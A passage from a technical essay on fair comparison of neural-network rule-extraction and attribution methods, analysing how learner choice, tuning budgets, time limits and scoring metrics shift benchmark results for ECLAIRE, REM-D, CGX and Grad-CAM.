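The two sets of runs differed in more than the learner. The CART runs used cost-complexity pruning, which cuts back branches that add too little accuracy for their size. C5.0 always ran with winnowing, which discards apparently useless features before the tree is grown. The ranges of μ differed too. For ECLAIRE and the baseline, the search started at five samples with C5.0 and at about two with CART. Two general-purpose tree learners would not normally be 23 points apart on the same data, so these settings probably account for some of the gap. For REM-D and DeepRED,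 the smallest μ fell from 25% of the samples to 10%, which may explain much of their small gain. The table therefore compares combinations of learner and settings, not learners alone. Even so, ECLAIRE's position relative to the baseline changed without any change to the design of either method.

### Methods by extractors: the factorial design

A factorial design runs every method with every learner, and the Letters experiment is a small example. For ECLAIRE and the pedagogical baseline, it gives four fidelities:

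| | C5.0 | CART | CART − C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical baseline | 60.3 | 85.2 | +24.9 |
| ECLAIRE | 55.7 | 85.3 | +29.6 |
| ECLAIRE − baseline | −4.6 | +0.1 | |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor. The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes:

main effect of the method = (−4.6 + 0.1) / 2 = −2.25 points

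main effect of the learner = (24.9 + 29.6) / 2 = 27.25 points

interaction = 0.1 − (−4.6) = 29.6 − 24.9 = 4.7 points

(Some textbooks halve the interaction.) The learner's main effect is twelve times the size of the method's. The interaction is also larger than the method's main effect, so the average of −2.25 describes neither column well, and an experimenter should report the two columns separately. The standard error of the interaction is again about 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the C5.0 runs, so confirming the interaction would take more folds or more networks.

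These four numbers also show how badly an unmatched comparison can mislead. If ECLAIRE had used CART and the baseline C5.0, ECLAIRE would have won by 25.0 points. With the learners swapped, it would have lost by 29.5. The formula at the start of this section splits the 25.0 points into −4.6 for the design and 29.6 for the learner. Switching the baseline to CART instead gives +0.1 for the design and 24.9 for the learner. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the design and the learner interact. The design's contribution depends on the learner, so no single number captures it.

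The variant of ECLAIRE that also uses the inputs leads the baseline by 4.4 points with C5.0 and by 3.6 with CART, so the interaction is only −0.8 and the main effect of 4.0 is a fair summary. With CART, the lead is more than ten standard errors. This is the best-supported claim about hidden layers on this task because it holds with both tree learners.

An average over more methods isn't necessarily more informative. CART adds an average of 18.1 points across all five methods in the Letters table, but the gains range from 4.9 to 29.6. Adding or dropping a method that barely works, such as DeepRED on this task, would shift the average without changing anything about CART.

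### CGXplain: a new learner and a new algorithm at once

Hemker and colleagues suspected that tree learners caused most of the problems with earlier decompositional methods, including huge rule sets and unstable results. A direct test would run ECLAIRE with column generation in place of C5.0 and change nothing else. Their decompositional method, CGX-dec, changes the learner, but it also corrects the pedagogical rules instead of starting from nothing and translates hidden rules into input rules differently.

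Their baselines still separate some of these effects. Four of them are pedagogical and differ mainly in the learner. RIPPER builds rules greedily, one after another. Bayesian Rule Sets uses a probabilistic model to search for a small set of rules. C5.0 grows trees, and CGX-ped uses column generation. FICO is a dataset of 10,459 homeowners who applied for credit. These are the published fidelities in per cent.

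| Task | C5.0 | RIPPER | Bayesian Rule Sets | CGX-ped | ECLAIRE | CGX-dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 | 53.5 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| MAGIC | 85.4 | 91.9 | 84.6 | 90.4 | 87.4 | 91.5 |
| MB-ER | 89.3 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| MB-HIST | 89.3 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| FICO | 72.7 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 91.1 | 66.5 | 92.4 |

CGX-ped and CGX-dec share a learner, so the difference between them comes from using the hidden layers. This difference is zero on XOR and between 0.5 and 1.3 points on the other tasks. It is clearly larger than the spread between folds only on FICO. Hemker and colleagues observe that the gain grows with task difficulty, measured by the network's error. That seems plausible, but five tasks with such small differences are weak evidence.

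Changing the learner matters far more. Among RIPPER, Bayesian Rule Sets and CGX-ped, fidelity differs between the best and worst by 6.3 to 7.4 points on four tasks and by 38.9 points on XOR. In the 2021 benchmark, ECLAIRE led PedC5.0 by at most 2.0 points on tasks other than XOR. A pedagogical method with a well-chosen learner could easily overturn leads that small, and on MAGIC, RIPPER reaches 91.9%, compared with 87.4% for ECLAIRE.

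The most instructive row is XOR, a task on which PedC5.0 fails and which the 2021 benchmark used to show the value of hidden layers. Column generation and Bayesian Rule Sets do as well as ECLAIRE on it without using the network's hidden layers, and column generation needs only 3.6 rules on average, compared with ECLAIRE's 87. The pedagogical baseline therefore failed because its learner builds rules greedily, not because it treats the network as a black box. The hidden layers helped ECLAIRE work around that weakness.

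ECLAIRE and CGX-dec differ in both learner and procedure, so comparing them can't show which one is responsible for the main improvement, a smaller rule set. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE produces 392 rules and CGX-dec produces 7.4. The pedagogical methods suggest that the learner accounts for much of this difference, since C5.0 produces 57.8 rules on MAGIC and CGX-ped produces 5.0. How much CGX-dec also gains from discarding unhelpful rules is unknown. Separating the two effects would require two missing runs, ECLAIRE with column generation and CGX-dec's procedure with C5.0.

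There may be a third difference between the two methods. On the four tasks in both papers, nearly all the figures for ECLAIRE and C5.0 match those in the 2021 paper, down to the standard deviations. Hemker and colleagues trained new networks and searched for new training settings. Fresh runs would be very unlikely to reproduce the old results so closely, so they probably copied the figures. If they did, ECLAIRE and CGX-dec explain different networks, and so do C5.0 and CGX-ped. The comparisons among RIPPER, Bayesian Rule Sets and the two CGX methods don't have this problem.

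Two entries also look wrong. C5.0's fidelity on MB-ER is 93.0% in the 2021 paper but 89.3% here. The lower figure matches its value on MB-HIST, so someone may have copied the wrong row. On FICO, the table lists 84.9% accuracy for ECLAIRE's rules and 81.8% for C5.0's, while the network and every other method are near or below 71%. The accuracy and fidelity columns are very likely swapped for these two methods. If so, CGX-dec's fidelity lead over ECLAIRE is 7.5 points, not 25.9.

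### Comparing attribution methods at the same layer

Attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input influenced a prediction, have a similar problem. For images, Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps from the last layer with a spatial layout, weights them by their gradients, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient usually trace the prediction back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that Grad-CAM therefore explains only the last part of the network, which is a much easier task.

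To compare methods at the same layer, they split the network into two functions:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

Everything up to the chosen layer belongs to f_pre and counts as preprocessing. Each method then explains the remaining layers, f_explain, by assigning attributions to the values at the chosen layer. The tests covered every method at the input, a middle layer and the final spatial layer. Each test image was a two-by-two grid of pictures from four different classes, and the score was the share of a class's positive attribution that fell on the right picture. A method that spreads its attribution evenly over the grid scores 25%.

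Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient were barely better than that at the input, but about as good as Grad-CAM at the final layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found the same pattern across seven convolutional networks. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer where people normally use it.

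Comparing methods at the same layer can also reveal differences that the choice of layer had hidden. In another test, Rao and colleagues put the same class in two corners of the grid. They gave each picture its own classifier, so that no other picture could influence the result. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient assigned almost all of the attribution to the correct corner. Grad-CAM at the final layer marked both corners, because it averages gradients over the whole image and can't tell them apart.

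As with rule extraction, the experimenter can mistake the effect of a component for the effect of the method. The parallel isn't exact, because moving to a later layer also shortens the part of the network that the method has to explain, whereas replacing C5.0 with CART leaves the network and the question unchanged.

Other components have similar effects. Rao and colleagues found that blurring Integrated Gradients attributions at the input of VGG19, a convolutional network, made them score higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring also helped Input×Gradient on VGG19, but not on networks with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values between layers. The benefit also disappeared on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, which is good evidence that this step was the cause. *How to Probe* (2025) reports that the quality of attributions can depend heavily on how the final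 classification layer was trained, even when the rest of the network stays frozen. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight methods on six network designs and four datasets and found that different settings can produce different rankings.

Recent benchmarks control some of these factors but not always the layer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks with the same data, preprocessing and metrics. They conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. But on transformers, they apply Grad-CAM at the final block, while the gradient methods go back to the pixels. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ score highest at locating objects by bounding boxes on convolutional networks and most transformers, and the difference in layers may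 explain part of that lead. Their stricter test with pixel-level masks also suggested that the high scores came largely from a metric that saturates.

### When a shared component is unfair

Sharing a component can bias a comparison, because one method may depend on it more than another. Grad-CAM localises badly at early layers, so a benchmark that compared all methods only at the input would rank it low for a use that few people intend. In a related result, *HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and finds that no existing method is reliable on every family of vision transformer, because each relies on assumptions about the network that some designs violate.

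Rule extraction has the same difficulty. CGX-dec uses column generation to penalise large rule sets. C5.0 has no such explicit penalty, so making CGX-dec use it would remove part of the method's design. Even ECLAIRE, which was designed with C5.0, may be at a disadvantage with that learner on Letters, because ECLAIRE's hidden rules create unbalanced yes-or-no questions there. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave the rarer answer more weight, which helped only slightly. The pedagogical baseline does not involve these questions, so if this explanation is right, the 4.6-point deficit comes partly from the shared learner.

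The solution is to report two comparisons. In the matched comparison, every method uses the same learner, preferably repeated with at least two learners so that interactions between method and learner can show up. In the own-learner comparison, each method uses its own best learner, either the one its designers recommend or one the experimenter picks on validation data. The matched comparison helps researchers judge whether a design is an improvement, and the own-learner comparison helps users choose a complete tool.

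If a method wins both comparisons, the result is fairly reliable. If it wins only with its own learner, users may still want it, but its designers shouldn't credit the win to the algorithm alone. On Letters, every method did better with CART, so an own-learner comparison limited to these two learners would give 85.2% for the baseline, 85.3% for ECLAIRE and 88.8% for the variant with inputs. DeepRED's designers chose C4.5, which the 2021 benchmark left out. Including it would have shown how much difference the upgrade to C5.0 made.

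Some methods can't be run on every network. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, two methods that read a transformer's attention weights work on only one of the seven transformers and not on the convolutional network. It is better to leave those cells of the results table empty and state the reason than to count them as failures or average different methods over different sets of networks.

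The extra runs take little time for most methods. At the published speeds, running all five methods on Letters with both learners, over five folds and for a single value of μ, takes about 16 hours. DeepRED and REM-D account for 90% of that time. An experimenter with less time could run those two with C5.0 only and the other three with both learners, which would take about eight hours.

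## How much tuning each method receives

After fixing the network and the learner, the experimenter still has to choose μ for each extraction method. A method can score higher because the experimenter tried more values of μ for it, or better-chosen ones. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, warn that unless researchers tune every algorithm in a comparison, one may come first only because it was tuned the most. It is hard to say what equal tuning means, though few people would dispute that every method deserves it.

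### Rival meanings of equal tuning

An experimenter could give every method the same computing time, number of configurations, range of values or expert effort, or run every method at its default settings. These aims conflict. On XOR in the 2021 benchmark, an extraction took an average of 0.19 seconds with PedC5.0, 4.15 seconds with ECLAIRE and 116 seconds with REM-D. Those times were measured at the winning values of μ, so the table, which assumes a default of μ = 2, gives only a rough calculation for one fold.

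| What is equal | PedC5.0 | ECLAIRE | REM-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 configurations each | 3 seconds | 58 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 10 minutes each | 3,158 configurations | 144 configurations | 5 configurations |
| Range of μ from 2 to 15 | finishes | finishes | does not finish |
| Default of μ = 2 | finishes | finishes | does not finish |

If every method gets the same number of tuning attempts, REM-D uses 28 times as much computing time as ECLAIRE. Giving them equal time instead allows REM-D five attempts and PedC5.0 thousands, far more than there are useful values of μ. Equal time is also ambiguous, because ECLAIRE could run on six threads, so ten minutes of elapsed time may mean up to an hour of processor time. Using the same range or default value of μ for every method excludes REM-D, which did not finish within the six-hour limit at any μ below 25.

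Another problem with defaults is that they can be worse than a configuration drawn at random, as Eggensperger and colleagues report. This affects comparisons that follow *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2018), which recommends setting parameters by "standard practice rules", because those rules will often mean using the defaults. Defaults show what a user gets without tuning, which is useful to know, but a low score may only mean that the designer picked a poor default.

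Expert effort is the hardest to equalise. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that people search better ranges for methods they understand well, and that the past experience behind those ranges is often impossible to measure. Tuning each method until its score stops rising is an alternative, but Eggensperger and colleagues often see long flat stretches between improvements, so it is difficult to know when a search has finished.

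The right definition of fair tuning depends on who will use the result. Someone with one evening and one laptop needs a comparison that gives every method the same amount of time. A researcher who wants to know which design is better needs each method tuned until further tuning no longer improves it.

### The grids of μ in the ECLAIRE benchmark

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned only μ in the 2021 benchmark, so the search budget for each method and task is the number of μ values they tried. These values were evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum. The table gives μ as a number of samples or, with a per cent sign, as a share of the training samples.

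| Task | ECLAIRE: range | Values | Best | REM-D and DeepRED*: range | Values | Best (REM-D / DeepRED*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2–15 | 14 | 2 | 25–35 | 11 | 33 / 30 |
| MB-ER | 2–15 | 14 | 5 | 5–15 | 3 | 5 / 5 |
| MB-HIST | 2–15 | 14 | 9 | 5–15 | 3 | 5 / 5 |
| MAGIC | 50–200 | 7 | 50 | 500–1,000 | 11 | 700 / 700 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.05–0.15% | 11 | 0.08% | 2–10% | 17 | 2.5% / 3% |
| Letters | 5–15 | 11 | 8 | 25–50% | 6 | 30% / 30% |

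PedC5.0 had the same grid as ECLAIRE on XOR, Letters and the two breast cancer tasks, and ten values from 5 to 50 on the two physics tasks.

ECLAIRE was tuned over more values than REM-D on four tasks and fewer on MAGIC and MiniBooNE. Multiplying the number of values by the published running times suggests that ECLAIRE's search took less time on all but the breast cancer tasks. It would have taken about 7 minutes per fold on MAGIC, compared with 65 for REM-D, and about 14 minutes per fold on MB-ER, compared with 8.

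Dodge and colleagues argue that when the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, a larger budget would not have changed the result. When the other method wins, either the method or its larger budget could be the reason. By this rule, ECLAIRE's wins over REM-D on MAGIC and MiniBooNE hold whether the budget is measured in attempts or time. Its 2.4-point lead on MB-ER could be due to its larger budget, since ECLAIRE had 14 attempts and REM-D had three.

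But the rule does not specify where the values lie, and this is the biggest inequality in the benchmark. On four of the six tasks, the two ranges do not overlap. On MiniBooNE, REM-D's best μ is 31 times ECLAIRE's.

### What the six-hour limit did

On the physics tasks, most configurations of REM-D and DeepRED* ran for more than six hours, either because extraction was slow or because it produced so many rules that applying them to new inputs was slow. The experimenters raised μ until the runs finished. The six-hour limit probably applied to all five folds together. DeepRED* averaged 3,983 seconds per extraction on MiniBooNE, so five folds would have taken about 5.5 hours, leaving little room for a smaller μ.

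On Letters, the raised μ kept the trees inside REM-D from splitting any group with less than a quarter of the samples, although an average letter accounts for only about 4% of them. REM-D did about as well there as random guessing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues themselves describe the rivals' rule sets on MiniBooNE as over-pruned, meaning the trees were too small to capture the network's behaviour. REM-D's scores on the large tasks therefore show what it can do in six hours on a 2016 laptop, but how faithful its rules would be at a small μ remains unknown.

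A time limit can also distort the choice among configurations of the same method. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (Pincha, Dimnaku et al., 2026) studied this with networks that predict how physical systems evolve. The original benchmark used little or no tuning and stopped every run after 12 hours, but later papers treated its results as if they came from fully tuned models. Pincha and colleagues kept the 12-hour limit, tried at most a few dozen configurations per dataset, and got lower errors than both published versions of this type of network on 15 of 17 tasks, even though their networks received only one past state of the system and the original ones received up to four.

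Seven of the 17 winning runs were still improving when time ran out. On one dataset, extending the limit to 36 hours reduced the error by a further factor of 4.7. Pincha and colleagues explain that a time limit favours small models and training schedules that improve quickly, even if others would do better given more time. Similarly, a time limit on rule extraction favours a large μ.

### When the best value is at the edge of the grid

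If the best value of μ is the lowest or highest one tried, a better value may lie outside the grid. ECLAIRE's best μ on XOR was 2, the lowest in its grid, but this is harmless because a node needs at least two samples to split. On MAGIC, its best μ was 50, again the lowest, but the experimenters could have gone lower. They started PedC5.0 at 5 on the same task, and one ECLAIRE extraction at μ = 50 took less than a minute. A smaller μ would have produced more than ECLAIRE's 396 rules, but it might well have raised fidelity. The tuning is therefore more likely to have understated ECLAIRE's 2.0-point lead over PedC5.0 on MAGIC than to have overstated it.

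Other methods also did best at the edge of their grids. REM-D and DeepRED* did best at μ = 5 on both breast cancer tasks, the lowest of their three values, while ECLAIRE's grid went down to 2. PedC5.0 did best at its lowest value on Letters, where ECLAIRE's best value was inside its grid, so this baseline's 4.6-point lead over ECLAIRE there could be an underestimate.

A best value away from the edges of the grid suggests that the grid was wide enough, but doesn't prove it. With five folds, neighbouring values of μ can change rank by chance, and fidelity may rise again at untested values. REM-D's best μ on XOR is 33, but its grid covers only 25 to 35.

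A large search allows a more systematic check of whether the ranges searched were wide enough. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn tasks such as controlling robots and playing games from recorded data. The researchers counted how often a configuration had at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range, both among the best tenth of configurations and among all of them. If the ranges had been too narrow, good configurations would have clustered near the edges. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

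### Why authors tune their own method better

ECLAIRE's designers ran the benchmark themselves, as designers of new methods usually do. Boulesteix and Eugster describe how this can favour the new method even if nobody intends to cheat. Designers improve a method by trial and error on the datasets they have, so by the time they publish, it suits those datasets unusually well. If a programming error makes a competing method perform badly, they may accept the result, whereas they would look for the error if their own method performed badly. They may also give a competing method poor parameter values or use a variant that experts know to be weak. Boulesteix and Eugster note that over twelve years, hundreds of papers on classifying gene-activity data reported that their new method beat the existing ones, which suggests that something was wrong with the comparisons.

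They call a comparison study neutral if it meets three conditions:

- Its main aim is the comparison, not the introduction of a new method.
- Its authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier is less neutral than someone who has often used several of them.
- The authors choose the performance measures, methods and datasets on rational grounds.

Boulesteix and Eugster advise against relying on a paper that introduces a new method for a neutral comparison of the competing methods, even if the new method is ignored. The competing methods probably received too little attention to perform at their best.

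The 2021 benchmark fails the first condition because its purpose was to introduce ECLAIRE. But Shams worked on both ECLAIRE and REM-D, so lack of expertise probably doesn't explain REM-D's low scores. The team also published its grids, which many papers don't do. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language processing conference, only 8% gave the range of values searched and 10% gave the number of configurations.

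### How far favourable choices can move a ranking

Tuning is one of several decisions that can favour a method. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured the effect of four others. They took the results of an existing study of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, left the tuning as it was, and varied these decisions:

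- which of the 18 datasets to include (nine options)
- which performance measure to use (two options)
- what to enter when a method fails to produce a result (four options)
- how to combine results across datasets (four options)

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and another four came second. Even Kaplan-Meier, a baseline that uses no information about individual patients, reached third place. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

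Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who makes the four decisions one at a time and always keeps the option that suits a favoured method, since an honest researcher wouldn't search all 288 combinations for the best one. Eight methods reached their best possible rank, and three more came within one place of it. For 11 of the 13 methods, the procedure changed no more than two decisions. The choice of performance measure and datasets mattered most, and rankings varied more when there were fewer datasets.

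These results come from a single study in which many methods performed almost equally well, so small changes could easily reorder them. ECLAIRE and PedC5.0 are also close enough on most tasks that small changes could easily reorder them. Similar changes would be unlikely to reverse the order of ECLAIRE and REM-D on MAGIC and MiniBooNE, where the gaps are 6 to 7 points.

As one remedy, Nießl and colleagues suggest labelling the methods A, B, C and so on until the analysis is complete. This would help less in rule extraction, because anyone who knows REM-D would recognise it by its running time and its thousands of rules.

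### Scores as a function of the search budget

Instead of choosing one budget, an experimenter can show the results for many. Dodge and colleagues propose plotting the expected best validation score against the number of configurations tried. The experimenter draws B configurations at random, scores each on validation data, and sorts the scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The estimate for a budget of n configurations is

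E(n) = Σ v_j · [(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over j from 1 to B. If someone draws n times from the B scores, (j/B)ⁿ is the probability that every draw is v_j or lower. The bracket is therefore the probability that v_j is the highest score drawn. The curve requires no extra runs, because the search has already produced all the scores.

This formula allows the same configuration to come up twice, which wastes an attempt, so its estimates are too low on average for any n above 1. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove this and give an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score over all possible sets of n different configurations:

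U(n) = Σ v_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose that, with four random configurations each, method X reaches fidelities of 86, 87, 88 and 89%, and method Y reaches 60, 70, 84 and 94%. These are the expected best fidelities in per cent:

| Configurations tried | X, E(n) | Y, E(n) | X, U(n) | Y, U(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | 77.0 | 87.5 | 77.0 |
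| 2 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

By the unbiased formula, X is better for someone who will try one or two configurations, and Y for three or more. A benchmark that reported only the best of four would hide X's advantage at small budgets. The biased formula still puts X ahead at three configurations, because the bias is larger for Y, whose scores are more spread out. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real text classification results. With 25 configurations, the biased formula wrongly put a simple network ahead of a more complex one at budgets of 20 to 25.

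Curves also cross in practice. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional network on a task of rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 configurations, and the network was better after that. Each training run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network (on different hardware), so all 50 logistic regression runs would take as long as two network runs. If the horizontal axis showed time instead of the number of configurations, the network would need a much larger budget to catch up.

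The ECLAIRE paper gives only the best result for each method, apart from a plot for ECLAIRE on MiniBooNE, so readers can't draw these curves. The grids are evenly spaced instead of random, but U(n) would still be correct for someone who tries n values from the grid in random order.

The grids in the 2021 benchmark have only 3 to 17 values, so the curves would be rough at best. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for such curves without assuming how the scores are distributed. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) reports that, in experiments with 48 configurations, such bands became uninformative beyond a budget of eight. Its own method remains informative at larger budgets by assuming that scores near the best configuration follow a particular pattern.

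### How sensitive the methods are to their settings

Unequal tuning does more harm when scores depend strongly on the settings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call ECLAIRE's sensitivity to μ one of its biggest limitations, and say that large tasks require extensive tuning. Other changes affect the results much less. On MiniBooNE, extracting rules from only half of the training data reduced fidelity by less than 0.5 points and halved the running time.

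They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, choosing μ between 10⁻⁵N and 10⁻⁴N for N training samples. This doesn't match their own results. For the 20,000 samples in Letters, the rule gives values between 0.2 and 2, but the best μ for ECLAIRE with C5.0 was 8. None of ECLAIRE's six best values in the grid table is within the recommended range, and on MiniBooNE the whole range is below the smallest μ that finished in time. The exponents may be a slip, but either way a user can't rely on this rule and will have to tune μ.

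Evidence on other explanation methods is more scattered. One example is the blur setting that lifted Integrated Gradients above Grad-CAM on VGG19. The most extensive recent evidence comes from outside interpretability. Omi and colleagues trained about 200 models for most combinations of algorithm and dataset in their continuous-control tasks, and compared the tuned results with runs that followed the original papers' recommended settings as closely as possible. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ ranked above the algorithm IQL with the recommended settings but below it after tuning. Rule-extraction methods have fewer settings than these algorithms, so the effect may be smaller for them, but researchers should not assume it is absent.

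### Should a method lose for being costly to tune?

The unequal grids are partly defensible on practical grounds. A method that takes days to tune is of little use to someone with a laptop, so REM-D's loss on MiniBooNE may have been fair. Because the number of rules REM-D has to process multiplies as μ falls, even a computer ten times as fast might allow only a slightly smaller μ.

A benchmark should report running time and fidelity separately. If running time determines which values of μ are included in the grid, it also affects the fidelity score, and readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a poor design or a lack of time. The ECLAIRE paper reports running times, but its main results table lists the fidelities of REM-D and ECLAIRE on MiniBooNE together, as if both methods had been tuned equally.

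*Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), a benchmark of methods that learn from linked database tables, reports tuning more openly. It allows 30 configurations for LightGBM, a decision-tree method that needs little compute, but only 10 and 4 for two neural networks that need much more. It lists these limits with the running times, so readers can see that a narrow win for LightGBM might be due to its extra tuning, while a win for the network with four configurations would be convincing. A rule-extraction benchmark could report the same information, along with how many of each method's configurations finished.

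If long runtime counts against REM-D, it must also count against ECLAIRE, which led PedC5.0 by only 0.5 points on MiniBooNE. In the time ECLAIRE took for one extraction on that dataset, PedC5.0 could have run through its whole grid of ten values three times, or tried other C5.0 settings left untuned in the benchmark.

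## Which score picks the best configuration

Whatever the search budget, the best value of μ depends on the score used to compare configurations. A smaller μ usually gives more rules, a longer running time and, up to a point, a closer match with the network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report the "highest performing" rule set for each method and add in an appendix only that it did best on the test data, without naming the score in either place.

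This affects how to read their results table, which gives accuracy, AUC, fidelity, size and running time for one configuration per method. If μ was chosen by fidelity, a method might have been more accurate at another value. The table gives the number of rules at the chosen μ, not the fewest the method could have produced.

### Accuracy, AUC and fidelity on an unbalanced task

On MB-HIST, the constant rule that always predicts the common tumour subtype is more accurate not only than every extracted rule set but also than the network (91.3% against 91.2%). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is harder to fool. It is the probability that a classifier gives a random sample from one class a higher score than a random sample from the other, with ties counting half. A rule set that outputs only a class has just two possible scores, and its AUC is then a simple average:

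AUC = (share of the common subtype recognised + share of the rarer subtype recognised) / 2

The published AUCs appear to be averages of this kind. The two classes in XOR are almost equal in size, so this average should be close to the accuracy. For all three decompositional methods, the AUC is 0.4 points below the accuracy. If the formula also applies to MB-HIST, accuracy and AUC together determine the share of each subtype that the rules classify correctly. The last two columns and the constant rule's fidelity come from this calculation. All figures except the number of rules are in per cent.

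| Rule set | Accuracy | AUC | Fidelity | Rules | Common subtype recognised | Rarer subtype recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rule | 91.3 | 50.0 | about 85 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| C5.0 | 89.7 | 63.5 | – | 8 | 95 | 32 |
| PedC5.0 | 87.9 | 72.5 | 89.3 | 13 | 91 | 54 |
| DeepRED* | 88.9 | 73.6 | 89.3 | 599 | 92 | 55 |
| REM-D | 89.4 | 74.5 | 89.4 | 71 | 93 | 56 |
| ECLAIRE | 88.9 | 77.4 | 89.4 | 30 | 91 | 63 |

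REM-D leads ECLAIRE on accuracy, ECLAIRE leads on AUC, and they tie on fidelity. Over the whole dataset, ECLAIRE recognises about 10 more of the 147 rarer tumours than REM-D but mislabels about 19 more of the common ones. This puts REM-D ahead on accuracy, which counts every tumour equally. ECLAIRE leads on AUC because that score gives the two subtypes equal weight, so one rarer tumour counts as much as about ten common ones. Neither lead is reliable, since treating the folds as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the 0.5-point gap in accuracy and 3.4 points for the 2.9-point gap in AUC.

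Fidelity also needs a baseline. The network seems to assign about 85% of the samples to the common subtype, so the constant rule would match the network on about 85% of them. The four extraction methods score only four or five percentage points higher.

Accuracy would be a risky score for choosing μ here. If μ exceeds the number of training samples, C5.0 can never split a node, and every method returns a default label that is right 91.3% of the time. A search by accuracy would choose this empty rule set over all the published ones. The grids for MB-HIST stopped at μ = 15, so the search never tried values that large, but a sensible result shouldn't depend on the grid ending early.

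Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues are therefore right to prefer AUC on MB-HIST. They make the same argument on MiniBooNE, where C5.0 and PedC5.0 are slightly more accurate than ECLAIRE. The argument is weaker there because the larger class makes up 71.9% of the samples, so always predicting that class would be almost 20 points less accurate than any of these three methods. In both cases, they argue for AUC where a competitor is more accurate, and readers can't tell whether they preferred it before seeing the results.

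They also take ECLAIRE's higher AUC on MB-HIST as a sign of higher fidelity. But AUC compares the rules with the true labels, and the fidelities are tied. A balanced fidelity would test the claim by measuring agreement separately for each class the network predicts and then averaging the results.

### Comparing rule sets of different sizes

On MiniBooNE, the scores disagree most about size. The total numbers of terms are approximate because each is the average number of rules multiplied by the average rule length.

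| Method | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Total terms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | – | 91.7 | 114 | 690 | 87 |
| PedC5.0 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 151 | 900 | 87 |
| DeepRED* | 86.4 | 84.2 | 263 | 1,170 | 3,983 |
| REM-D | 87.3 | 85.2 | 1,183 | 6,190 | 2,981 |
| ECLAIRE | 94.6 | 91.4 | 1,485 | 8,630 | 2,931 |

ECLAIRE has 13 times as many rules as C5.0 at nearly the same accuracy. It has ten times as many as PedC5.0 and agrees with the network on about 130 more of the 26,013 test samples in each fold. Whether the extra agreement justifies the extra rules depends on what the rules are for. A person is unlikely to read all 1,485 rules, but a program could use them to look up the reason for a single prediction.

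The Pareto front lets us compare such results without deciding how much a rule is worth. A rule set dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and the front consists of the rule sets that no other dominates. With fidelity and number of rules as the scores, PedC5.0 dominates REM-D and DeepRED* on MiniBooNE, while PedC5.0 and ECLAIRE are both on the front. At the published values, PedC5.0 is on the front for all six tasks, and ECLAIRE for all but Letters. REM-D and DeepRED* are never on it, although the six-hour limit kept them from being run with small values of μ on most tasks.

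Adding scores makes the front less informative. If average rule length counts as a third score, all four extraction methods are on the MiniBooNE front, because DeepRED* and REM-D have shorter rules. If total terms is the only measure of size, PedC5.0 dominates both DeepRED* and REM-D. A benchmark should therefore use only a few scores that matter to readers.

A front built from one configuration per method can still mislead, since each method could have produced larger or smaller rule sets. A fairer comparison uses every configuration in the search and fixes either the size or the fidelity. For method m on the frozen network f*, the experimenter picks one of these on validation data:

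- matched size: the λ with the highest fid(m, λ, f*) among configurations with at most K rules
- matched fidelity: the λ with the fewest rules among configurations whose fidelity is at least φ

Suppose that two methods with three configurations each produce these invented results:

| Method | Large μ | Medium μ | Small μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 rules, 88% | 60 rules, 90% | 200 rules, 91% |
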